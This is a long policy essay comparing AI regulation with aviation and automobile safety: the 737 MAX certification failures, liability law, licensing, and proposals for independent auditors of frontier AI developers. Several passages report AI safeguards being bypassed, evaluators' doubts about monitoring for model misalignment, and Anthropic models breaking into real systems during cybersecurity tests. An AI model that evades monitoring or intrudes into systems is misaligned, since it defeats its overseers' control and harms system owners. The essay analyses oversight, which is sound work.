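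Even good AI safeguards fall far short of aviation's reliability figures. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. If 1 percent of attempts succeeded at random, an attacker who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, so the risk is less alarming than it sounds. But the company's argument then depends more on failures doing little harm than on failures being rare.

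Certification also depends on knowing how people will use the aircraft. The flight manual sets limits on speed, weight and altitude, and the maker has to show that the aircraft is safe only within those limits and in the weather the standards specify. A general-purpose model has no such limits. People ask it about almost anything and connect it to tools that did not exist when its developer tested it. Developers also change their models often. Anthropic built and deployed its new classifier within 18 days, while the FAA usually takes years to approve a modified aircraft type.

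An AI model can do harm before it is released. Thieves could steal its parameters, or the developer's staff could lose control of it while using it for research. A certificate required only at release would come too late to prevent these harms. Aviation partly addresses this problem by requiring an experimental certificate before a prototype's first test flight. An AI regulator could likewise require approval before a developer uses a powerful new model internally. Anthropic's proposed framework would cover some of these risks by including internal use in risk reports and requiring developers to protect their models from theft. But the proposed powers to block a model apply to deployment, and Anthropic does not propose requiring approval before training or internal use.

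### Safety cases and tests of dangerous capabilities

One response to these problems is to ask for a safety case instead of a failure rate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify the hazards and argue that it has controlled them, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three co-authors described how safety cases could work for AI. A developer might argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, or that it would behave well even if it could do harm.

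Safety cases suit new technology because the developer does not have to follow a fixed list of rules. But they also make wishful thinking easy. In 2006, a fire destroyed a British military Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan and killed all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and had missed the danger that caused the fire.

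The simplest argument in an AI safety case is that the model is not capable enough to be dangerous. Testers remove the safeguards and see whether the model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. If skilled testers cannot get useful help from it, the developer doesn't need to show how often the safeguards fail. The testers may not have tried hard enough, but the argument is still much easier to support than a claim that the safeguards fail only once in a billion times.

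The argument that a model is harmless because it lacks dangerous capabilities stops working as models improve. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it cannot argue that the underlying model is harmless. It has to show that Fable 5's safeguards hold, which is much harder. Tests of dangerous capabilities are therefore most useful for deciding which models need closer scrutiny, much as the FAA demands more evidence for systems whose failure would be catastrophic.

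### Delay, incumbents and Anthropic's interests

Approval before release takes time. If AI models had to pass even a five-year review, a model approved today would have been built before ChatGPT came out. No one proposes anything so slow for AI, and the June order allows 30 days at most. But even short delays do harm, because the models that help attackers also help defenders. Axios reported that losing the two models hurt allies' cyber defences, and that OpenAI had called the government's reviews of its own model unsustainable. A delay is easier to justify if the review can find serious problems and the government can act on them.

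Approval can also protect established companies, which can spread the cost over more sales. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would exempt most start-ups, but they would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The FAA, by contrast, certifies a new airliner whatever the size of its maker. Any such threshold gives up some safety to protect competition. A threshold based on tested capabilities, which Anthropic suggests moving toward over time, would at least exempt developers because their models were less dangerous.

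Critics also see self-interest in Anthropic's proposal. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic stands to gain from rules that make competitors do what it already does, such as publishing risk reports, and it has promised substantial money to promote its proposals. But the rules would also expose it to fines that rise with its worldwide revenue, and it still called for government power to block models on the day the government took two of Anthropic's own models off the market.

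The early aviation industry also wanted federal certificates for commercial reasons, and the certificates were useful anyway. But aircraft makers could not choose a lenient examiner. Anthropic acknowledges that AI developers might look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, at least in high-stakes cases.

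## Who does the checking

Most of the people who check an aircraft design on the FAA's behalf work for the company that designed it. In 1993, congressional auditors found that manufacturers' employees did as much as 95 percent of the certification work.

### Why and how the FAA delegates

The agency has too few engineers to do the work itself. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. The agency's aircraft certification service had about 1,300 people at the time. Aircraft makers also have most of the expertise. The engineers who know a new flight control system best are usually the ones who designed it, and a company can pay them more than the government can.

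For decades the FAA appointed individual designees, who drew a salary from the manufacturer but answered to an FAA engineer in the same field. A 2005 FAA rule created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which the FAA authorises a whole company unit instead. The company chose and managed the unit's members, while the FAA approved the unit's procedures and audited its work. By the late 2010s Boeing's unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 staff.

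The FAA decides which parts of each project to keep for itself, and it can delegate more as the work goes on. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification plans at first, each covering one area of the design. By November 2016, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### MCAS

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011, nine months after Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its competing A320. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, so Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. When the nose was already high, the engine casings produced extra lift, which made it too easy to raise the nose further. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

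MCAS was first designed for rare high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when sensors showed both a steep angle between the wing and the oncoming air and a high g-force, and it could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016, test flights showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this, dropped the g-force condition and let the software move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty angle sensor could now set it off. If the pilot corrected the tail and the sensor still gave a false reading, MCAS would act again five seconds later.

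Boeing classified an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". Under the FAA's limits, a fleet of 350 aircraft, each flying eight hours a day, could have a major failure about every five weeks, but a catastrophic one only about every 980 years. Classifying the activation as catastrophic would also have ruled out relying on one sensor.

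The classification depended on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and start correcting it within about four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. In later simulator tests, Boeing reproduced the tail's movement but not the other alarms that a faulty angle sensor triggers, the NTSB found in 2019.

### What the FAA did not know

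Boeing did not tell the FAA about the 2012 simulator result. In 2013, its employees discussed how to describe MCAS. They worried that calling it a new function would bring more scrutiny and pilot training, so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system. A Boeing employee whose job was to represent the FAA agreed with this decision.

In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The agency's training specialists agreed because they believed that MCAS worked only at high speed. That November the pilot saw in a simulator that it also worked at low speed. He told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to the regulators, but he did not correct the specialists' mistake. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the specialists, though a jury acquitted the chief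 technical pilot of fraud in 2022. Some of the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had been extended to low speed, but according to the inspector general, the agency's key certification engineers did not.

### The crashes and the inquiries

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a wrongly calibrated angle sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The pilots' manual had not mentioned MCAS. On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after take-off from Addis Ababa. By then Boeing had told airlines how to respond, and the crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail. They could not turn the backup hand wheel at the speed they were flying. They switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people and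 bringing the total to 346. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

Indonesian investigators named nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the reliance on one sensor and the missing manual entry, as well as the repair of the sensor, the airline's maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. In October 2019, an international panel of regulators reported that Boeing had given information about MCAS to separate groups at the FAA in fragments, so nobody there could easily see how the system had changed. In September 2020, the House transportation committee was harsher, blaming Boeing's assumptions and secrecy and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight".

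A committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation disagreed in January 2020. It judged the delegation system sound and found that certifying the MAX as an entirely new type would not have made the plane safer.

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves each new member of a large maker's unit and assigns staff to advise them. Companies face penalties for pressuring members. They must also tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input. The agency cannot delegate the safety assessment of a novel feature until it has checked the maker's assumptions about how pilots will react.

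### The door plug and Boeing's powers since

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel so that a supplier could repair some rivets, then closed it without refitting the four bolts that held it in place or recording that they had opened it. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training, guidance and supervision of its factory workers, and found that the FAA's weak surveillance had contributed.

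The FAA limited production of the MAX to 38 a month, and raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. It had already stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual aircraft, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue them again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors alternating weeks. Boeing kept throughout its wider authority to approve designs, which the agency renewed in 2025 for three years.

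The reforms did not end pressure on the people who check for the FAA. In September 2025 the agency proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million. It alleged, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a MAX that the member thought did not comply, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule.

### Delegation or commercial pressure

The FAA had never delegated the decision about pilot training for the MAX, which is often cited as proof that companies cannot check themselves. The agency's own specialists made that decision and got it wrong because Boeing misled them. More federal engineers would not have helped unless they had run their own tests or seen Boeing's. FAA staff also failed on other work they had kept. The House committee found that FAA managers sided with Boeing when agency engineers wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables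 against debris from a broken engine.

Commercial pressure explains much of the rest. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed simulator training, so Boeing had a strong reason to play down MCAS. The door plug failure resulted from faulty factory work and did not involve design approval.

Delegation made the pressure more dangerous. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the unit members who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. An independent inspector would have had less to fear, and the Boeing employee who agreed to play down MCAS might have warned the FAA if he had worked for the agency. Flying became far safer during decades of heavy delegation, so delegation can work. But the regulator must be able to tell which questions to keep for itself, and with MCAS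 the FAA could not.

### Hassabis's standards body

AI has the same shortage of outside experts, and no regulator with powers like the FAA's to delegate. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, calls for a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers fund FINRA to police their own industry, and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. The new body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

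The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for up to 30 days of review before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before developers could deploy them in the United States. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter and eventually write secret ones of its own. It could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew, a power that Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) opens with.

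Industry money would let the body pay salaries closer to those of the AI companies, but it also invites comparison with credit-rating agencies, which, before the 2008 financial crisis, were paid by the sellers of the securities they rated. The Council on Foreign Relations article by Tabassi and her co-authors calls that the closest analogy. FINRA guards against industry influence by having more public members than industry members on its board, though the article warns that the public members' interests can shift over time. A levy on the whole industry would avoid one fault of the credit-rating system, since no developer could take its business to a more lenient evaluator, but developers could still push collectively for easy tests.

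Tabassi and her co-authors also point out that, unlike FINRA, a body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and some of its findings would be national security secrets.

### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, relies on private auditors. Its middle tier starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. Developers in that tier would have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. The top tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in development spending, covers roughly five companies. They would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously.

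These organisations would have 72 hours to refer a catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A suspension would last 45 days at first and 90 days once the order was final. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Congress's audit office would report each year on whether the auditors were still independent of the companies.

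That link between a private checker and a public power resembles aviation's arrangement more closely than Hassabis's plan does. The public side is weak, however, because the bill creates a new under secretary to run the system but provides no money, and smaller developers' auditors have no duty to refer anything. The bill would also override state laws on audits, including California's and New York's. Anthropic's own variation on the bill leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that variation stronger in some ways and weaker in others, and doubted that it was better than passing nothing.

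Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, the companies voluntarily pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House set deadlines, Reuters reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

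### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has gone further than the Accord asks. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Amodei compared the arrangement to banking regulators' practice of placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. In November OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes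 independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Access | What the checker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's ODA unit | Boeing, with FAA approval of new members | That of an employee | Refuse approval on the FAA's behalf |
| Hassabis's body | One body for the whole industry | Up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first | Eventually, keep a model off the US market |
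| FRONTIER Act, largest developers | The developer, from a licensed list | Continuous assessment | Refer a catastrophic risk to the government |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Close to that of an employee | Publish, with some redactions |
| OpenAI's evaluators | OpenAI | Within an agreed scope | Publish, with redactions and possible delays |

METR's earlier work was much more limited. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September. It had ten business days with the model and relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including 212 benchmark scores and an interview with one employee. METR was not paid, which removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic could edit the text.

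### What METR found

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm. It rated the overall risk "low", up from "very low" in February, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

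Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, checked that argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

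The review shows how a checker can accept a company's conclusion and still find that the reasons for it will stop holding as capabilities rise. It was a light review, based only on the internal version of the report and written before METR's staff began working inside Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it and did neither.

METR has been similarly critical before. In March, METR (2026) found weak reasoning in an Anthropic report on sabotage, along with minor misbehaviour that the company had missed. In May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion about automated research, though it accepted the conclusion on other grounds. Outside checking also helped indirectly, after Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models broke into real systems. While gathering transcripts for METR,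 it found a fourth case in a set that the search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

As outside evaluators have gained more access, more of their evidence has been kept secret. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators saw extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR could still disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions. These included the conclusion, unwelcome to Anthropic, that its July models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk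 Report*, 2026).

### Private auditors or a public agency

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at will. METR's published criticisms count against the charge that it is too friendly to be useful. The point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

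Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, still prefers private auditors to a federal agency. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that an AI regulator would serve the White House, because since a Supreme Court decision in June 2026 the president can dismiss the head of any federal agency except the Federal Reserve. His model is accounting, whose international standards body began in 1973 as a professional club. In 2001 its board became full-time and independent of the industry that funded it. From 2009 a group of securities regulators could veto appointments to the board, but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the body's standards. He says auditors have no comparable written standard to check AI companies against.

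His worry about political control is reasonable, given how abruptly the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June. But private auditing has failed badly too. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron while earning large consulting fees from it. After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect auditing firms.

The objection that a public agency would lack expertise is weaker than it first appears. Gadinis himself notes that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a general way past its safeguards and published the result. OpenAI gave the institute access voluntarily. A statute could make such access compulsory, which private evaluators cannot do themselves. A public agency could also choose the evaluator and pay for the work from a levy on developers. Private specialists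 would still do most of the testing, as manufacturers' engineers do in aviation, but their access and future contracts would no longer depend on the company whose model they were testing.

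## Licences, insurance and lawsuits

Crash tests and design approvals apply to machines. Governments also decide who may operate a machine, and courts and insurers decide who pays when it hurts someone.

### Pilots and airlines

American pilots earn certificates in stages, each allowing more kinds of flying. According to *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, a private pilot may carry passengers but not for pay, a commercial pilot may fly for hire, and only an airline transport pilot may fly for a large or regional airline. Applicants must pass written, oral and flight tests, often with a private examiner who acts for the FAA. Airline pilots also need a current medical certificate and must stop flying for airlines at 65.

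The FAA can revoke a pilot's licence without waiting for an accident. In October 2009, two Northwest Airlines pilots who were busy with their laptops flew about 150 miles past Minneapolis. They landed safely, but the FAA revoked their licences within a week.

An airline needs its own certificate. The FAA examines its managers, manuals, maintenance and training, and the Department of Transportation checks its finances and insurance. Taking a certificate away is harder, because doing so can close a company. In February 1996, FAA staff recommended that the discount airline ValuJet go through certification again, and their superiors did not act. On 11 May a fire brought down a ValuJet flight in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. It was the airline's third major accident in eleven months. Five weeks later the FAA grounded ValuJet, which was flying again by the end of September.

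Drivers can ignore the loss of a licence more easily than airlines can. American researchers have estimated that as many as three-quarters of people with suspended licences keep driving. An airline could not keep flying in secret, because it publishes its schedule.

### The 1,500-hour rule

In February 2009 a Colgan Air flight stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people. Congress responded in 2010 by ordering stricter licences for first officers, the second-in-command pilots. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) put this into effect by requiring first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 flight hours. They had previously needed only 250. Military pilots can qualify with 750 hours, and graduates of approved aviation degrees with 1,000 or 1,250.

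The crash gives the rule little support, because both pilots had more than the 1,500 hours it requires. The captain had 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244, according to *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*. But members of Congress pointed out that the first officer had fewer than 1,500 when Colgan hired her a year earlier, the Flight Safety Foundation reports.

Boss and colleagues examined 50 major US airline accidents from 1991 to 2010. Only two of the first officers had fewer than 1,500 flight hours, and investigators did not blame the pilots in either case. The researchers took this as evidence against the 1,500-hour rule, but they did not count how many first officers across the industry had so few hours. If 4 percent did, we would expect two accidents in 50 by chance. If only 1 percent did, those pilots were in four times as many accidents as expected.

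The rule probably had little direct effect on safety, though the pilots' union makes a bolder claim for it. ALPA (2026) reports nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents in the 20 years before the rule, and a 99.8 percent fall in the fatality rate between 2010 and 2024. But the FAA did not enforce the rule until August 2013, and by then US passenger airlines had gone more than four years without a fatal crash. European airlines hire first officers with a few hundred hours, after training designed for airline work, and have a comparable safety record. The Air Current, an aviation news service, suggests the rule had an indirect effect by giving pilots more power to push back against their employers.

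The rule also makes pilots scarcer, which benefits those who already have the certificate. Average starting pay for first officers at regional airlines rose from about $52 an hour in 2021 to $93 in 2024, though GAO attributes the shortage in those years mainly to early retirements during the pandemic. In 2022 Republic Airways asked to hire graduates of its own training programme with fewer hours than the rule requires. *Bending the 1,500-Hour Rule?* (Werfelman, 2022) reports that regional airlines backed the request and pilot groups opposed it. The FAA refused. Republic's chief executive, Bryan Bedford, became head of the FAA in 2025.

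### Young drivers

The evidence for graduated driving licences is better. A teenager first drives under supervision, then drives alone with limits on night driving, young passengers or both, and later gets a full licence. US states began adopting the system in 1996.

Cochrane's *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* reviewed 34 studies, all of which found fewer crashes. Among 16-year-olds, crashes fell by a median of 15.5 percent in the first year.

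*Graduated driver licensing and fatal crashes involving 16- to 19-year-old drivers*, a 2011 study by Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Steve Marshall, compared states and periods with and without the system from 1986 to 2007. Under the stronger programmes, fatal crashes were 26 percent lower among 16-year-olds but 12 percent higher among 18-year-olds. For all four ages together, the difference was 3 percent, which could have been due to chance. Counting weaker programmes too, the researchers estimated 1,348 fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds and 1,086 more among 18-year-olds, according to MDedge.

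Some teenagers may wait to get a licence until 18, when most states' restrictions no longer apply, and then start driving with no practice. Others may reach 18 with less experience of driving at night or with friends in the car. Foss and his co-authors still concluded that the programmes work. *Licensing programs reduce deaths among youngest drivers* (UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health, 2011) notes that the researchers counted only fatal crashes. The evidence that graduated licences protect 16-year-olds is strong, but the licences may only postpone some of the deaths they prevent at that age.

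Restrictions on new drivers seem to reduce crashes more than lessons do. A review of reviews, *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?*, cites an American review that found no convincing evidence that high-school driver education reduces crashes. The UK government's *Novice driver research findings* warns that such courses can do harm by getting teenagers licensed earlier.

### What a carmaker owes

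In the early twentieth century, a person hurt by a carelessly made product could usually sue only whoever had sold it to them. Carmakers sold to dealers, so injured drivers usually could not sue them. Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick at eight miles an hour when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed and threw him out. Buick had not tested the wheel, which it had bought from a company that had supplied it with 80,000 wheels without a known failure.

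Judge Cardozo ruled for MacPherson in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916). He held that a maker must take care if its product will probably be dangerous when badly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use it without further tests. Buick could not rely on its supplier's reputation, because it was "responsible for the finished product". The dissenting judge objected that the ruling went further than any earlier New York decision. Other states gradually adopted the rule.

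For another fifty years, most courts held carmakers responsible only for defects that caused crashes. In 1964, a head-on collision drove the steering column of Erling Larsen's Chevrolet Corvair into his head. He argued that a better design would have reduced his injuries. General Motors replied that collisions were not part of a car's intended use, an argument that another federal appeals court had accepted in 1966.

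Judge Gibson (1968), in *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, called this view "much too narrow and unrealistic". He cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some point involved in a crash that injures or kills someone. Under the ruling, a maker had to take reasonable care, given the technology of the time, to protect people in a collision, but it did not have to build an accident-proof car. Lawyers call this the crashworthiness doctrine.

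*Larsen* put into law what De Haven and Stapp had shown about survivable crashes, but its effect on car design is harder to establish. General Motors had begun fitting energy-absorbing steering columns in its 1967 models, and a federal standard required them from January 1968, two months before the decision. Later lawsuits may have pushed carmakers beyond the standards, but no one has separated the effect of lawsuits from that of regulation and ratings.

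### Whether meeting the standard is a defence

The 1966 Safety Act stops states from setting standards that differ from the federal standard for the same aspect of a car's performance. It also provides that complying with a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". These clauses can conflict when a jury finds that a car was unsafe even though it met every federal standard.

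In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit over a missing airbag. The version of Standard 208 that applied to the car let makers choose among passive restraints, and the government had wanted a mixture so that it could compare them and avoid a public backlash. A verdict that effectively required airbags would have defeated that plan.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. Mazda Motor of America, Inc.* (2011) limited that defence. Thanh Williamson died in a 2002 collision while sitting in a minivan seat that had only a lap belt. Her husband and daughter, who had shoulder belts, survived. Standard 208 allowed either type of belt in her seat, but the government had allowed lap belts there mainly because it thought shoulder belts would not be worth the cost, and it was not trying to preserve a mix of belt types. All eight justices who took part let the lawsuit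 proceed. Federal safety standards are therefore usually a minimum, so a carmaker that meets them can still lose in court.

### Limits on what aviation companies pay

Airlines got more protection than carmakers. The Warsaw Convention of 1929 presumed that an airline was at fault for injuries on international flights, but limited damages to about $8,300 per passenger unless the airline had acted with wilful misconduct. Governments wanted uniform rules and feared that one crash could ruin a young airline.

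The Montreal Convention of 1999 removed the overall limit on what airlines owe for a passenger's death or injury. The airline must pay proven losses up to a threshold even if it did nothing wrong. Since December 2024 the threshold has been 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies), or about $200,000. The airline must also pay losses above the threshold unless it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. Countries in the convention must make their airlines carry adequate insurance.

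American makers of small aircraft won a different kind of protection, a time limit on lawsuits. They shipped 17,811 aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined models in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991. The makers blamed lawsuits, many of them over aircraft that were decades old. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against the maker once an aircraft with fewer than 20 seats was 18 years old. Each new part had its own 18-year period, and makers that had misled the FAA about a defect lost the protection.

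Cessna opened a new factory for piston aircraft in 1996, and by 2000 industry shipments had tripled to 2,816. That was still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure, so lawsuits were probably only part of the problem, along with high interest rates, fuel prices and competition from used aircraft. The strong economy of the late 1990s would have helped sales anyway.

The law also let the economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok test how liability affects safety. They compared small aircraft before and after they turned 18 years old, when the maker's liability ended. Accidents became less likely after that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer expect the maker to pay. Shifting the cost of accidents from users to makers can therefore make users less careful. But the study doesn't show that makers need no liability, since the aircraft in it had already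 been built.

### Compulsory insurance

A lawsuit does little to deter a driver who cannot pay. Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, and almost every state now does. The minimum coverage is often small. California raised its minimum in 2025 to $30,000 for each person injured, far less than a serious injury can cost.

Insurance could make drivers careless because it spreads their losses, but insurers charge more to drivers with recent crashes or tickets. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied US states from 1970 to 1998 and found that wider insurance coverage led to more road deaths. Charging riskier drivers more evidently did not remove the problem, though compulsory insurance may still be worth having because it pays victims.

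Insurers have probably done more for safety through research. They founded IIHS in 1959, and it turned to crash and vehicle research after Haddon, the former federal safety chief, became its president in 1969. A sister organisation publishes insurance losses by make and model.

Insurers can also withdraw cover. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, they gave airlines seven days' notice that they were cancelling most cover for damage on the ground from war and terrorism. Airlines could not fly without it, so governments provided cover themselves, and the US government continued to do so until 2014.

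### Licences for AI developers, models and users

Licensing a model would resemble type certification for aircraft. Licensing a developer would be closer to certifying an airline. A regulator would check the company's security, staff and testing before allowing it to build powerful models, and could stop the company if it became careless. A licence for users would resemble a pilot's licence. Anthropic already runs a similar private system by restricting Mythos 5 to selected partners. Experience with young drivers suggests that limiting what new users can do would achieve more than requiring them to take a course.

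In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to take the licence away. Two months later Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at leading AI companies, listed licences among the options in their paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and that models spread quickly.

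Altman has since moved away from that position. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and in 2026 OpenAI objected to government reviews of its own model, though it also signed the voluntary White House Accord. Anderljung later helped lead the drafting of the EU's code of practice, which relies on evaluations and reports and requires no licence. Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who proposed licensing in 2023, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would make developers submit advanced models to federal testing before release. The June 2026 executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing.

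*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines why approval works for medicines. A drug company has a reason to behave well towards the regulator because it will need approval for its next drug. The same would be true of an AI company that releases several models a year. The US drug regulator also knows what the product is, who makes it and which harms to look for, and companies cannot easily hide their trials. AI regulators could identify the few companies that train the largest models, but would find it harder to define the product or measure its risks.

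Carpenter and Ezell also suggest that approval may be easier in an industry with few firms, which strengthens the usual objection that licences keep competitors out. The 1,500-hour rule shows that a requirement with weak evidence can survive when it benefits people who already meet it. Training compute, like flight hours, is easy to count and only loosely related to danger. Even if a regulator exempted small developers, established companies would still have the most staff available to attend its meetings.

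Open-weight models weaken every kind of AI licence. A regulator could punish the developer, but it could not withdraw copies that people had already downloaded, and users could run those copies without a licence. Some developers are also abroad. Licensing would work best before release, while a company in the regulator's jurisdiction still controls the model.

### Lawsuits over AI

American courts mostly apply ordinary negligence and product law to AI. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that this already gives voluntary standards some legal force. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat owner negligent for not having a working radio, though most tugs had none, because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo at risk. A court could likewise treat NIST's voluntary framework as evidence of what a reasonable developer does. But the framework doesn't require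 any specific safety result, so it would give a jury limited help.

One early question was whether AI software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question. In another suicide case, OpenAI argued in November 2025 that the harm came from misuse of ChatGPT that broke its terms. General Motors made a similar argument about intended use in *Larsen* and lost, because collisions were foreseeable. The AI cases may depend on whether the misuse was foreseeable and whether the chatbot caused the death, which is harder to prove than that a steering column caused an injury.

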